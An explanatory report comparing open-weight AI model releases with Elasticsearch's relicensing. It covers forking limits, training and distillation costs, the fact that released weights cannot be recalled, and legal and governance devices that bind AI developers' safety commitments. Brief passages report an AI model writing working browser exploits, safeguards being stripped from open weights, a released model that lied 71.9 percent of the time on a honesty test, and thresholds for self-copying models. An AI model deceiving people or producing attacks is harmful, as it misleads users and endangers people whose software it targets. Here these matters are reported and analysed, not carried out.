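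AI developers can release a smaller or older model on generous terms and keep the newest one closed. Elastic could not easily do the same with its one search engine, because last year's version and this year's were nearly the same product and customers needed the latest fixes. An AI developer can also move the boundary between its open and closed models with every launch, without editing a license or breaking a written promise. Meta moved it three times between April and October. Anyone trying to predict a developer's openness should therefore track how far its best open model lags behind its best closed one, as well as the wording of its licenses.

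## Why a copy of model weights is not a fork of source code

If Meta never opens another large model, people who downloaded Muse Spark Open can still run it. Amazon could not only run Elasticsearch 7.10.2 but develop it into new versions, which someone who has only a model's weights can rarely do.

### What people can do with a copy

Programmers write source code that other programmers can read. When Elasticsearch's error messages turned out to leak stored data in July 2021, an engineer with the code could find the lines responsible, correct them and test the fix. Amazon's engineers could also add features one at a time without rebuilding the rest.

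Muse Spark Open consists of 816 billion numbers that nobody chose individually. If it gives bad advice about a drug, an engineer has no faulty line of code to find. The engineer can train the model a little further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning), then test whether the advice has improved and whether anything else has become worse.

Developers themselves rely on further training. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta got a newer model without starting again. Weights are therefore easier to build on than a compiled program, but most people who hold them lack the material used to produce them. Ai2, an American non-profit that publishes the data and code behind its models, says researchers often get only the final weights, without the training data, code or checkpoints (copies saved earlier in training).

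### The conditions for a fork, applied to weights

Every lasting fork of a relicensed program started with the program's complete source code. A model's weights are enough to run the model, but not to build the next one.

Engineers who fork an unfamiliar program can learn it by reading its source code, as OpenTofu's engineers did. They could learn much less about how to train a model from its weights, because the weights contain no record of failed experiments. Most of the people who remember those experiments still work for the model's developer.

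A funder with revenue at stake may be easier to find. Cloud companies that host open models would lose business if developers stopped releasing them. NVIDIA might too, because it sells the chips that companies need to run models on their own machines. NVIDIA is in a similar position to Amazon in 2021, since it can give a model away and earn money from the chips people use to run it.

Users can switch models more easily than search engines, which weakens the case for a fork. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in August as the most-requested developer on OpenRouter, after Google had led for 51 weeks. A company that dislikes Moonshot's new terms can try a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so it has little reason to pay for an independent successor to Kimi K2.

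Trusted governance is also harder to arrange. Dozens of companies can each write and review small changes to OpenSearch, but a large training run is more like a single big purchase. Somebody has to decide in advance what data to use, how large the model will be and who pays if the run fails.

### What training and fine-tuning cost

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs for models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had just published their accounts. Final runs took about 23 percent of such spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, generated training data and unreleased models.

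Reports of models that were very cheap to train can therefore mislead. In November 2025, reports put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*.

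A rough calculation shows how much less it costs to adapt a model than to train one. Training takes about six calculations for each token and each active parameter, meaning each parameter that the model uses for that token. So:

cost = 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ calculations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. The model has 55 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens of text. At the middle of the ranges that Denain and Wu use, a chip costs $2.25 an hour and runs at a quarter of its top speed, which is about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ calculations an hour. At that rate, the main training run would take 7.4 million chip-hours and cost about $17 million. NVIDIA's own cost may have been lower because it used newer chips and a more efficient number format.

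Suppose a company fine-tunes the same model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, or roughly 75 million words. The formula gives 37 chip-hours, which would cost $83. Real projects cost more, because a model this large needs many chips at once, and engineers have to prepare the data and usually make several attempts. But even if the computing cost a hundred times as much, the company would pay only about $8,000 for it.

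| What the money pays for | Computing cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Ultra on 100 million tokens | $83 in ideal conditions | Calculated |
| Main training run for Nemotron 3 Ultra | About $17 million | Calculated |
| MiniMax's research and development, one year to September 2025 | $141 million | Company accounts |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | About $500 million | Estimate by Epoch AI, a research group |
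| Anthropic's model training, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Press report |

The last figure comes from reporting, and Epoch AI treats it as Anthropic's total spending on research computing. Spending has risen a lot since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this includes running models for customers. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

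A rich company could afford a $17 million training run to fork a model. If each of Amazon's 40 frequent contributors to OpenSearch cost $300,000 a year, the company was already spending $12 million a year on that fork. The research is a bigger obstacle than the final run. If that run is only 10 to 23 percent of the total computing cost, a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra takes roughly $75 million to $170 million in computing to develop, and its owner has to spend heavily again on the next model.

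### How quickly a frozen model falls behind

Model weights do not wear out, so an insurer that uses a model to sort incoming letters can expect it to sort them just as well in five years, unless the letters change. For work like this, a permanent copy is nearly all the user needs. It is not enough for a company that sells a coding assistant, because that company competes with products built on newer models.

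OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how fast an open-weight model can fall behind newer models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability, on which gpt-oss-120b scores about 141. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, the company's best closed model, GPT-5, scored 150. By late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, so the gap had doubled from 9 points to 18 or 19 in under nine months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released that same month, scored nearly 152. These scores are uncertain by several points, especially for gpt-oss-120b, but the gap clearly widened.

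Open-weight models as a group have kept up with closed models much better than any single open model has. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. But tests that developers can see in advance may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

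Open-weight models keep up as a group because developers keep releasing new ones. If the releases stopped, people holding the old weights would fall behind as fast as the industry advanced, possibly in jumps. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap widens whenever a leading lab finds a new approach, as with reasoning models, and then narrows as others learn to copy it. Someone with only a frozen copy from before such a change would miss it altogether.

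### Continued training by a well-funded company

The closest equivalent to Amazon's fork would be for a company to keep training the last open weights. This can work well for a particular subject. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an experiment in which an unfinished version of a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano (3 billion active parameters), was trained on another 100 billion tokens, including new legal material. The legal material raised the model's average score on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. At the prices assumed above, the extra training would cost less than $5,000.

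NVIDIA had two advantages that most outsiders would lack. It could start from a checkpoint saved partway through the original training, and it could mix the legal texts with the kind of data the model had already learned from. Mixing helps because a model trained only on new material tends to lose some of its older skills. An outsider without the original data has to guess what mixture will work.

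Continued training can substitute for a developer's smaller updates, such as newer knowledge, better performance in one field or fixes for unwanted behavior. It is a poor way to get a much larger model or a different design, which usually requires training from scratch.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can save a lot of computing, and it works even if the stronger model's developer publishes neither weights nor data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. At Meta's July price for Muse Spark, $4.25 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $17,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on them would add about $2,000 by the formula above.

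The results of distillation depend heavily on the size of the student model. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse on other tasks. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts.

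Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it. A company that wants a model to act reliably over many steps will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own trial and error.

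Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on another developer's model. Amazon needed nothing more from Elastic after copying version 7.10.2, but a distiller needs a stronger model to learn from each time. The stronger model's developer can block the distiller's accounts or sell the model only to selected customers. If Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, distillers will have less to copy as a side effect.

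### Fully open models

A developer can remove much of the problem by publishing its data and code along with the weights, but few do. In Mozilla's August 2026 analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is probably the strongest 2026 release that comes close. NVIDIA published the finished model, the base model from before the final training stages, the training recipe and large amounts of data, under the OpenMDW 1.1 license (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA describes the model as equal in accuracy to leading open-weight models, but its own results are more mixed. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 56 to Kimi K2.6's 67 on a test of work in a computer terminal, and 72 to Kimi's 70 on a test of repairing real software.

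It is less certain that Nemotron 3 Ultra is fully open. NVIDIA says in the technical report that it is releasing the training data, but on its developer blog it says only that "much of the training data pipeline" is public. An outsider trying to repeat the whole training run might therefore have to replace some of the material.

Two non-commercial projects make a stronger claim to a complete release, though their models are smaller. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes a model family from Swiss public institutions in which everything from the data to the methods is "documented and reproducible". The family comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters and was updated to version 1.5 in 2026. Ai2 (2025) released its Olmo 3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, along with the full 5.9 trillion tokens of training data.

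A full training recipe is the closest thing an AI model has to source code. It lets an outsider repeat the original run, change one part and see what happens, without paying for the experiments that led to the recipe. But the outsider still has to buy the computing and employ people who can fix a run that goes wrong. NVIDIA reports instabilities during the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of which persisted after a switch to more precise arithmetic. Keeping up with the frontier also takes new research, because a recipe only reproduces an existing model.

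Ai2's experience shows how few people and funders such work can depend on. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded Ai2 $152 million for open AI infrastructure. That is generous for academic research, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending about that much on computing and infrastructure every day and a half. In March Ai2 lost its chief executive and some of its top researchers to Microsoft, GeekWire reported. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, the departing head of Olmo's later-stage training writes that he never got another big project of that kind going after Olmo 3. Ai2 is still publishing, and on November 30 it released Olmicro, a set of models for studying how training works, but the largest has only 2.7 billion parameters.

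On December 1 NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4, which it is developing with a coalition that includes Mistral, Databricks and Perplexity and plans to release from early 2027, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). If NVIDIA later closed the series, those partners would have experienced staff, an openly licensed predecessor and some reason to continue. But they would still need someone to pay for the chips, which NVIDIA can supply to itself for less than anyone else can buy them. The coalition resembles OpenSearch under Amazon, where outside contributors were useful but the project could hardly do without one company.

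### Copies that nobody can recall

The permanence of a released copy benefits users, but it also stops a developer from taking back a model that turns out, possibly months after release, to be dangerous. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). GLM-5.3 was already the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Z.ai and Hugging Face could remove the weights from their own pages, but neither could delete them from other people's machines.

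The developer of a closed model can block harmful requests, but people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review by more than 100 experts, concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

Publishing a new license doesn't help, because it changes nothing in the file. Even if the developer had kept the right to revoke the old terms, criminals would keep using the model after law-abiding companies stopped. The developer can sue violators only after identifying them, and it has no record of what people do with the model on their own computers.

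Releasing a safer version has a similar weakness. When Elastic fixed the flaw in its error messages, its users wanted the repair because the flaw exposed their own data. A safeguard against building weapons or breaking into computers restrains the person who runs the model. Careful users may install the safer version, but the people it is meant to stop have reason to keep the old one. Announcing a flaw and shipping a patch, which works when the flaw hurts users, therefore fails to remove an ability they want to keep.

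The developer's best opportunity to catch problems is therefore before release. A delay like Meta's ten weeks with Muse Spark 1.2 lets a developer watch real use while it can still change the model. The developer won't catch everything, since outsiders often find abilities it never tested for.

The harm a release adds depends on what else is available. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. Defenders with access to closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws. If one developer holds back an open model, another may publish something similar a few months later, so holding back delays misuse more than it prevents it. The Firefox attacks exploited slow delivery of fixes to users, so the delay is valuable if software companies use it to deliver fixes faster.

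### Scrutiny and the concentration of power

Supporters of open weights reply that closed models carry risks too. Mistral made this argument in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in the new edition of its AI Safety Index. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said the index penalizes open-source efforts. It argued that companies using its models can build in the safety controls their situation requires, and that it is dangerous for a handful of firms to decide in private what is safe for everybody. It called open, independently scrutinized models "the check on that concentration of power."

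The point about controls is sound for responsible customers, because a bank and a children's charity need different safeguards and each may know its needs better than Mistral does. But the point does not cover a user who wants no safeguards. Mistral also did not respond to the institute's survey, so it is harder for outsiders to credit it for unpublished safety work.

There is solid evidence that openness helps outside scrutiny, though it favors fully open models over those that publish only weights. Ai2 says independent researchers have used its releases to find unintended behavior and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace how models reuse human-written text. To show that a model has copied a passage from a particular book, a researcher needs to know whether the book was in the training data. Weights alone still allow more scrutiny than a hosted service does, because a researcher can examine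 the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

The argument about power is strongest for uses that large companies neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. Because the farmers' model runs on the phone, no company can cut them off by changing its prices or closing a service.

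Open weights spread control over the use of models more widely than control over their development. Only a few organizations can afford to train the next generation, and people who download a copy of the current one have no say in what those organizations decide. The number of independent developers is therefore a better measure of concentration than the number of downloads.

Neither side's case settles whether a particular model should be released. A small model that diagnoses plant disease has real benefits and little risk of catastrophe. A model that can write working attacks on a browser could do much more harm, and researchers could get some of the benefit of studying it through supervised access. Because release can't be undone, a developer should want stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service.

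### Safety tools that others can fork

The comparison with Elasticsearch holds fully for software that tests models, because that software is ordinary source code and programmers can read and repair every part of it. It sends a model a set of tasks, records what the model does and scores the results.

A good example is Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in May 2024 under the MIT License and develops with Meridian Labs, which builds tools for AI evaluation. If the institute released the next version under terms that allowed only British public bodies to use it, everyone else could keep the last MIT version, change it and publish their own versions.

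Meridian Labs would be the obvious maintainer, because its engineers already know the code. METR could also do it, since it used to maintain its own evaluation software, Vivaria, and later recommended Inspect for new projects, so it has the skills and a need for the tool. AI developers and other governments' safety institutes could contribute as well. The work would mainly be fixing bugs, supporting new models and keeping up with changes to the services that provide them, which a handful of engineers could manage without a large computing budget. Tests written for the old version would run on the fork, at least at first, so users could switch in an afternoon and still compare new results with earlier ones.

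The fork would include the tool but not everything the institute does with it. Evaluators need new tests as models become too capable for the old ones, and the institute keeps some of its most sensitive tests private. Evaluators also need access to the models, and a company that refuses to let outsiders test its closed model can keep refusing no matter what software those outsiders use.

NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench, announced on December 1 alongside Nemotron 4, could become a similar shared tool. It helps companies assess a model's risks in areas such as cybersecurity, bias and data protection. IT之家 lists Microsoft, Hugging Face, MITRE, Cisco and Scale AI among the contributors, any of which could afford to maintain a fork. Before building its safety checks around the tool, a company should find out whether the license permits forks and whether it covers the test data as well as the code.

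## What makes a commitment harder to withdraw

A company that builds its safety checks on an MIT-licensed tool can keep using its copy, whatever the tool's owner later decides. Elastic's "never" promise and Anthropic's pause commitment lacked that protection because each company kept control over its own promise. A promise is harder to withdraw when somebody else can block or penalize the change. Vendors, boards and lawmakers have tried several ways to give others that power, but few would have stopped Elastic in 2021 or Anthropic in February 2026.

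### Licenses, shared copyright and foundations

An irrevocable license binds a company tightly, but only for versions it has already released, so Elastic could still change the terms of its next version. Users do not have to go to court to rely on it, because they can keep using the software and point to the license if the company objects. A license could not have protected Anthropic's pause commitment, because that commitment involved nothing to license.

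Copyleft with shared copyright is stronger because it also covers future versions that contain outsiders' code. It is the only licensing arrangement that could have blocked Elastic's change outright, since any contributor could have sued over a version that put their work under new terms. But Elastic's staff had written nearly all the recent code, so the company could have rewritten the rest. Coding agents now make such a rewrite easier, so shared copyright works best when outsiders wrote a large part of the program. It works poorly for model weights because one company usually trains a model and copyright may not cover the weights.

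A foundation controls a project's name and its public repository. If Elastic had given both to the Linux Foundation in 2018, its engineers could still have built a restricted product from the Apache code in 2021. But that product would in effect have been a fork, which Elastic would have had to sell under another name while the foundation kept Elasticsearch open. Elastic had gone to court over its name, so that might have been enough to deter it.

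The foundation would then have needed engineers, because Elastic employed nearly everyone who worked on the code. A vendor can weaken a foundation's project without breaking any rule by moving its staff to other work. In AI, a foundation could own a testing tool or a set of released weights, but it could not make a developer pause training on the developer's own chips.

### Clauses that open the code on a set date

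If Elastic had adopted a four-year conversion clause like the one in the Business Source License, version 7.13.4, from July 2021, would have become open source by July 2025. The restrictions on each version would have had an end date, though the clause would not have prevented the license change itself. Such a clause is part of the license users already hold, so it takes effect even if the vendor changes its mind or goes out of business, but the vendor can still leave it out of the next version.

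Four years is too long for most AI models because they fall behind so quickly. A license for weights would probably have to convert within about a year to be much use.

A conversion clause also works only for weights that people already have. A developer that promises to publish a closed model on a certain date still has to upload the file, and Meta's promise about Muse Spark 1.2 depended on Meta doing so. A developer could instead leave the weights with an outside custodian, with instructions to publish them. The custodian would need excellent security and a plan in case testers found a dangerous ability a week before the date.

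### Public-benefit status

Company law can constrain a developer's conduct as well as its licenses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law means its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned share sale, the company says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

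Directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to balance profit against other interests, which permits them to make a costly decision but rarely requires it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk as an example. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have found it hard to refuse, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

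Similarly, Anthropic's directors may approve an expensive pause but are not required to. They could defend dropping the pause commitment in February with Anthropic's own argument that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe. Elastic's directors could have defended the license change under the same duty by arguing that hosting revenue paid for engineers whose work benefited every user.

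Delaware law lets stockholders with a large enough holding sue over how the directors balance competing interests, but members of the public cannot. Many of those stockholders bought their shares to make money.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also lets outsiders choose most of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees hold a special class of shares that at first let them elect one director in five and, over time, a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangement is designed to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The Trust has a purpose but no named beneficiaries, so the right to enforce its terms in court belongs to Anthropic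 and to groups of large, long-standing stockholders.

Directors chosen by the Trust did not make up a majority of Anthropic's board this autumn. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about the company's amended charter, reported in early October that the Trust could elect four of the seven directors but had left one seat empty. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others, with the chief executive breaking ties.

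The trustees also have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can influence a decision mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the Trust veto some decisions but not changes to the policy itself. The Trust must approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. The Trust and the board must also both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers' models already pose. But the board only has to consult the Trust before rewriting the policy, so the trustees cannot stop it from removing a pause commitment. They could replace directors afterward, but the new policy would already be in force.

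Stockholders can also overrule the Trust. Morley and his co-authors explained in 2023 that a large enough majority could amend its terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this could leave the trustees with little real power. The details are still hard to judge because the trust agreement was not public when loops wrote about it.

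The planned share sale gives much of that power to insiders. The seven co-founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and employees will get a separate class of shares with voting rights on a few issues. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report, adds that once most founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. That would make it harder for outsiders to replace the board quickly.

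This arrangement protects Anthropic's promises much better against outside investors than against the people who made them. The February revision came from inside the company. Employees are a real check because the founders need their votes to overrule the Trust, but employees don't vote on every safety decision.

A trust with one specific power could be more effective. If Elastic's charter had required outside trustees to approve any change to the license of its Apache code, Banon would have had to persuade them in January 2021. They might have agreed, given the dispute with Amazon, but he would at least have had to explain why the company's promise never to change that license no longer applied.

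### Notice periods and outside review

Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it can weaken a commitment on the same day it announces the change. By comparison, the Open Source Initiative normally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed license. A similar wait before weakening a safety policy would have given staff, customers and lawmakers time to object before the decision was final, though Anthropic could still have dropped the pause.

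According to loops, Anthropic must already tell the Trust before it takes certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It could easily add weakening the safety policy to that list.

Advance notice of a change helps most when people have an alternative. Amazon announced its fork a week after Elastic announced its new terms, and longer notice would have given Elastic's customers more time to plan. Anthropic's staff could use a notice period to argue against a change or look for other jobs, but nobody could fork the old commitment as Amazon forked Elastic's software.

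Outside review makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, reviewers see the Risk Report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they are free to publish their concerns about its conduct. Anthropic also promises a separate check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures.

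Reviewers judge a company against the current text of its commitments, so they could not have stopped Anthropic from changing that text in February. But they can make it riskier to break a promise secretly, which pushes a company that wants to escape the promise to rewrite it openly.

They could also help settle arguments about what a policy means. Gallagher describes two such arguments in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She works with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

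- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. Critics said that its framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

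Each company interpreted its own rule. A commitment may need an outside interpreter as much as it needs strict wording, because a company that interprets its own rules may never have to change them.

### What the law requires of a safety framework

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, makes some safety promises enforceable. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, risks from models they use only internally, and danger thresholds and safeguards, which the companies choose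 themselves.

The size limit leaves out many open-weight models. By the formula used earlier for training costs, the main training run for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a fifteenth of the limit.

SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define a material modification. The 30 days also appear to run from the date of the change, so a weaker framework could be in force for weeks before the public sees it. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires publication by the date the change takes effect.

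SB 53 is tougher on a company that keeps its framework but ignores it. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a violation, which matters because outsiders may have no way of discovering one.

The fine is tiny for a leading developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit would probably do more damage through publicity and the documents it made public.

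New York's RAISE Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar duties on companies that sign it. Gallagher complains that current laws contain "no barrier to weakening commitments when they become inconvenient." A company can generally rewrite its framework under any of these rules, as long as it follows the version in force.

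Companies have less room to withdraw safety commitments in Europe. Williams and Freund note that the EU's code of practice spells out duities in the AI Act. The Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a company cannot cancel that duty by editing its own safety framework. Companies that sign the code must also tell the EU's AI Office when they change their frameworks.

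A government can withdraw legal commitments too. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws.

### Anthropic's two documents

To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework shortly before the law took effect.

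| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary policy | Compliance with the law |
| Content | Specific promises, such as keeping ASL-3 protections and publishing Risk Reports | Risk levels with no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher |
| Penalty for not following it | None under SB 53's compliance rule, if that rule covers only the other document | Up to $1 million per violation |
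| How Anthropic can change it | The board consults the Trust, approves the new text and publishes it by the effective date | Anthropic publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |

Gallagher sees this as a way to minimize legal obligations. Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for having two documents, which is that they use different definitions. Its voluntary policy covers the most extreme dangers, such as threats to humanity's existence, while SB 53 covers any single incident in which certain kinds of AI misuse or failure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But this does not explain why the legal document promises less. A more likely reason is that Anthropic could have to pay a penalty for breaking any promise in it.

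The separation also meant that SB 53 did little to protect the pause commitment, which was in the voluntary policy. Using one document for both purposes would probably not have changed the result, because Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, and it did both immediately in February anyway.

SB 53 does apply to the voluntary policy in one way. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage catastrophic risk. If Anthropic said in a Risk Report that its programs for screening requests about biological weapons were running when it had switched them off, the attorney general could sue. The ban does not cover statements a company made reasonably and in good faith.

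### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Broadly, it must show that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. The FTC can act on a statement from a web page, even if there is no contract.

An honest change of plan is usually not deception, but a company is at more risk if it never meant to keep a promise or kept advertising it after deciding to break it. For Elastic, the risky period would have been between when it privately decided to change the license and when it announced the change on January 14, 2021, while its old page, with the word "never", was still up. An investigator would need internal documents to show when Elastic decided. Anthropic announced its change openly, so customers who signed up later could hardly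 claim that the old policy had misled them.

The FTC would also find a promise easier to enforce if customers could show that it affected their choices. A hospital might choose an AI service because the developer promises not to train on patients' records, and it could show that the promise affected its choice. Few customers could show that a promise to pause training affected theirs.

The FTC can subpoena a company's internal documents before deciding whether to bring a case. If it finds deception, it can seek an order setting rules for the company's future conduct, with penalties for breaking them. A promise in such an order would be much harder to withdraw than one in a company policy, because the company could not change the order by itself.

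### The case for commitments that can change

A commitment that nobody can withdraw is dangerous if it is wrong. In 2023 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. It later decided that these abilities, at the level it had described, called for more testing rather than ASL-3 safeguards. If outsiders had been able to block that revision, Anthropic might have spent money and staff time on a poorly chosen safeguard. Williams and Freund do not expect any current safety framework to remain adequate as models change, and warn the industry against settling on one approach too early.

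Strict enforcement may also discourage companies from promising much. Anthropic's thin compliance document suggests this is a real problem, though one example isn't enough to tell how common it is. If a law banned every weakening of a published framework, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to publish the weakest framework allowed.

Gallagher argues that companies should not write the rules at all. She compares AI safety to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards for American public companies and a federal regulator oversees it. A company cannot rewrite a standard that someone else sets, and the standard also binds its competitors, which removes Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause. Anthropic says in its policy that third-party oversight of all leading developers is probably the best solution. An outside body can also make mistakes, and its mistakes would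 affect every developer at once. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards.

Permanence is riskiest for model weights because nobody can recall a released model that turns out to be dangerous. A fixed release date creates a similar problem because the date may arrive before the safety tests are finished. A developer that wants to bind itself to openness should therefore include an exception for serious danger and let someone outside the company decide when it applies.

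Making commitments easy to strengthen and hard to weaken would also help, but it is difficult to decide which changes count as weakening. When Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in July 2026, it said the new wording better captured the danger it meant, but a critic could say the change made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". An outside reviewer could publish an opinion on each change before it took effect.

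Permanent procedures are safer than permanent technical thresholds. A rule that requires 60 days' notice, published reasons and an outside opinion does a company little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, but a badly chosen threshold can stop useful work or let a dangerous model through. Procedural rules would not have kept Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, but the company would have had to defend its decision before it took effect.

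| Device | Commitment it binds | Who can enforce it | How a company gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable license | Terms of released versions | Every user | Puts the next version under new terms |
| Copyleft with shared copyright | Terms of future versions that contain outsiders' code | Any copyright holder | Gets everyone's consent or rewrites their code |
| Foundation | The project's name and open license | The foundation | Moves its staff to a new project with another name |
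| Scheduled conversion | Opening of each released version by a set date | Every user of that version | Leaves the clause out of the next version |
| Public-benefit status | Directors' duty to consider a public purpose | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Directors strike a different balance |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outsiders' power to choose most directors | Trustees, and in court the company and some stockholders | Founders and employees overrule the Trust together |
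| Notice period | A delay before a change takes effect | Depends on whether it is in a charter, a contract or only a policy | Waits until the period ends |
| Outside review | Compliance with the current policy | Reviewers, through publicity | Rewrites the policy |
| SB 53 | Following the published framework and describing it honestly | California's attorney general | Publishes a weaker framework with a justification |
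| RAISE Act | Publishing a framework and following it | New York's attorney general | Rewrites the framework |
| EU code of practice | Signatories' safety frameworks | The EU's AI Office | Rewrites the framework, within the limits of the AI Act |
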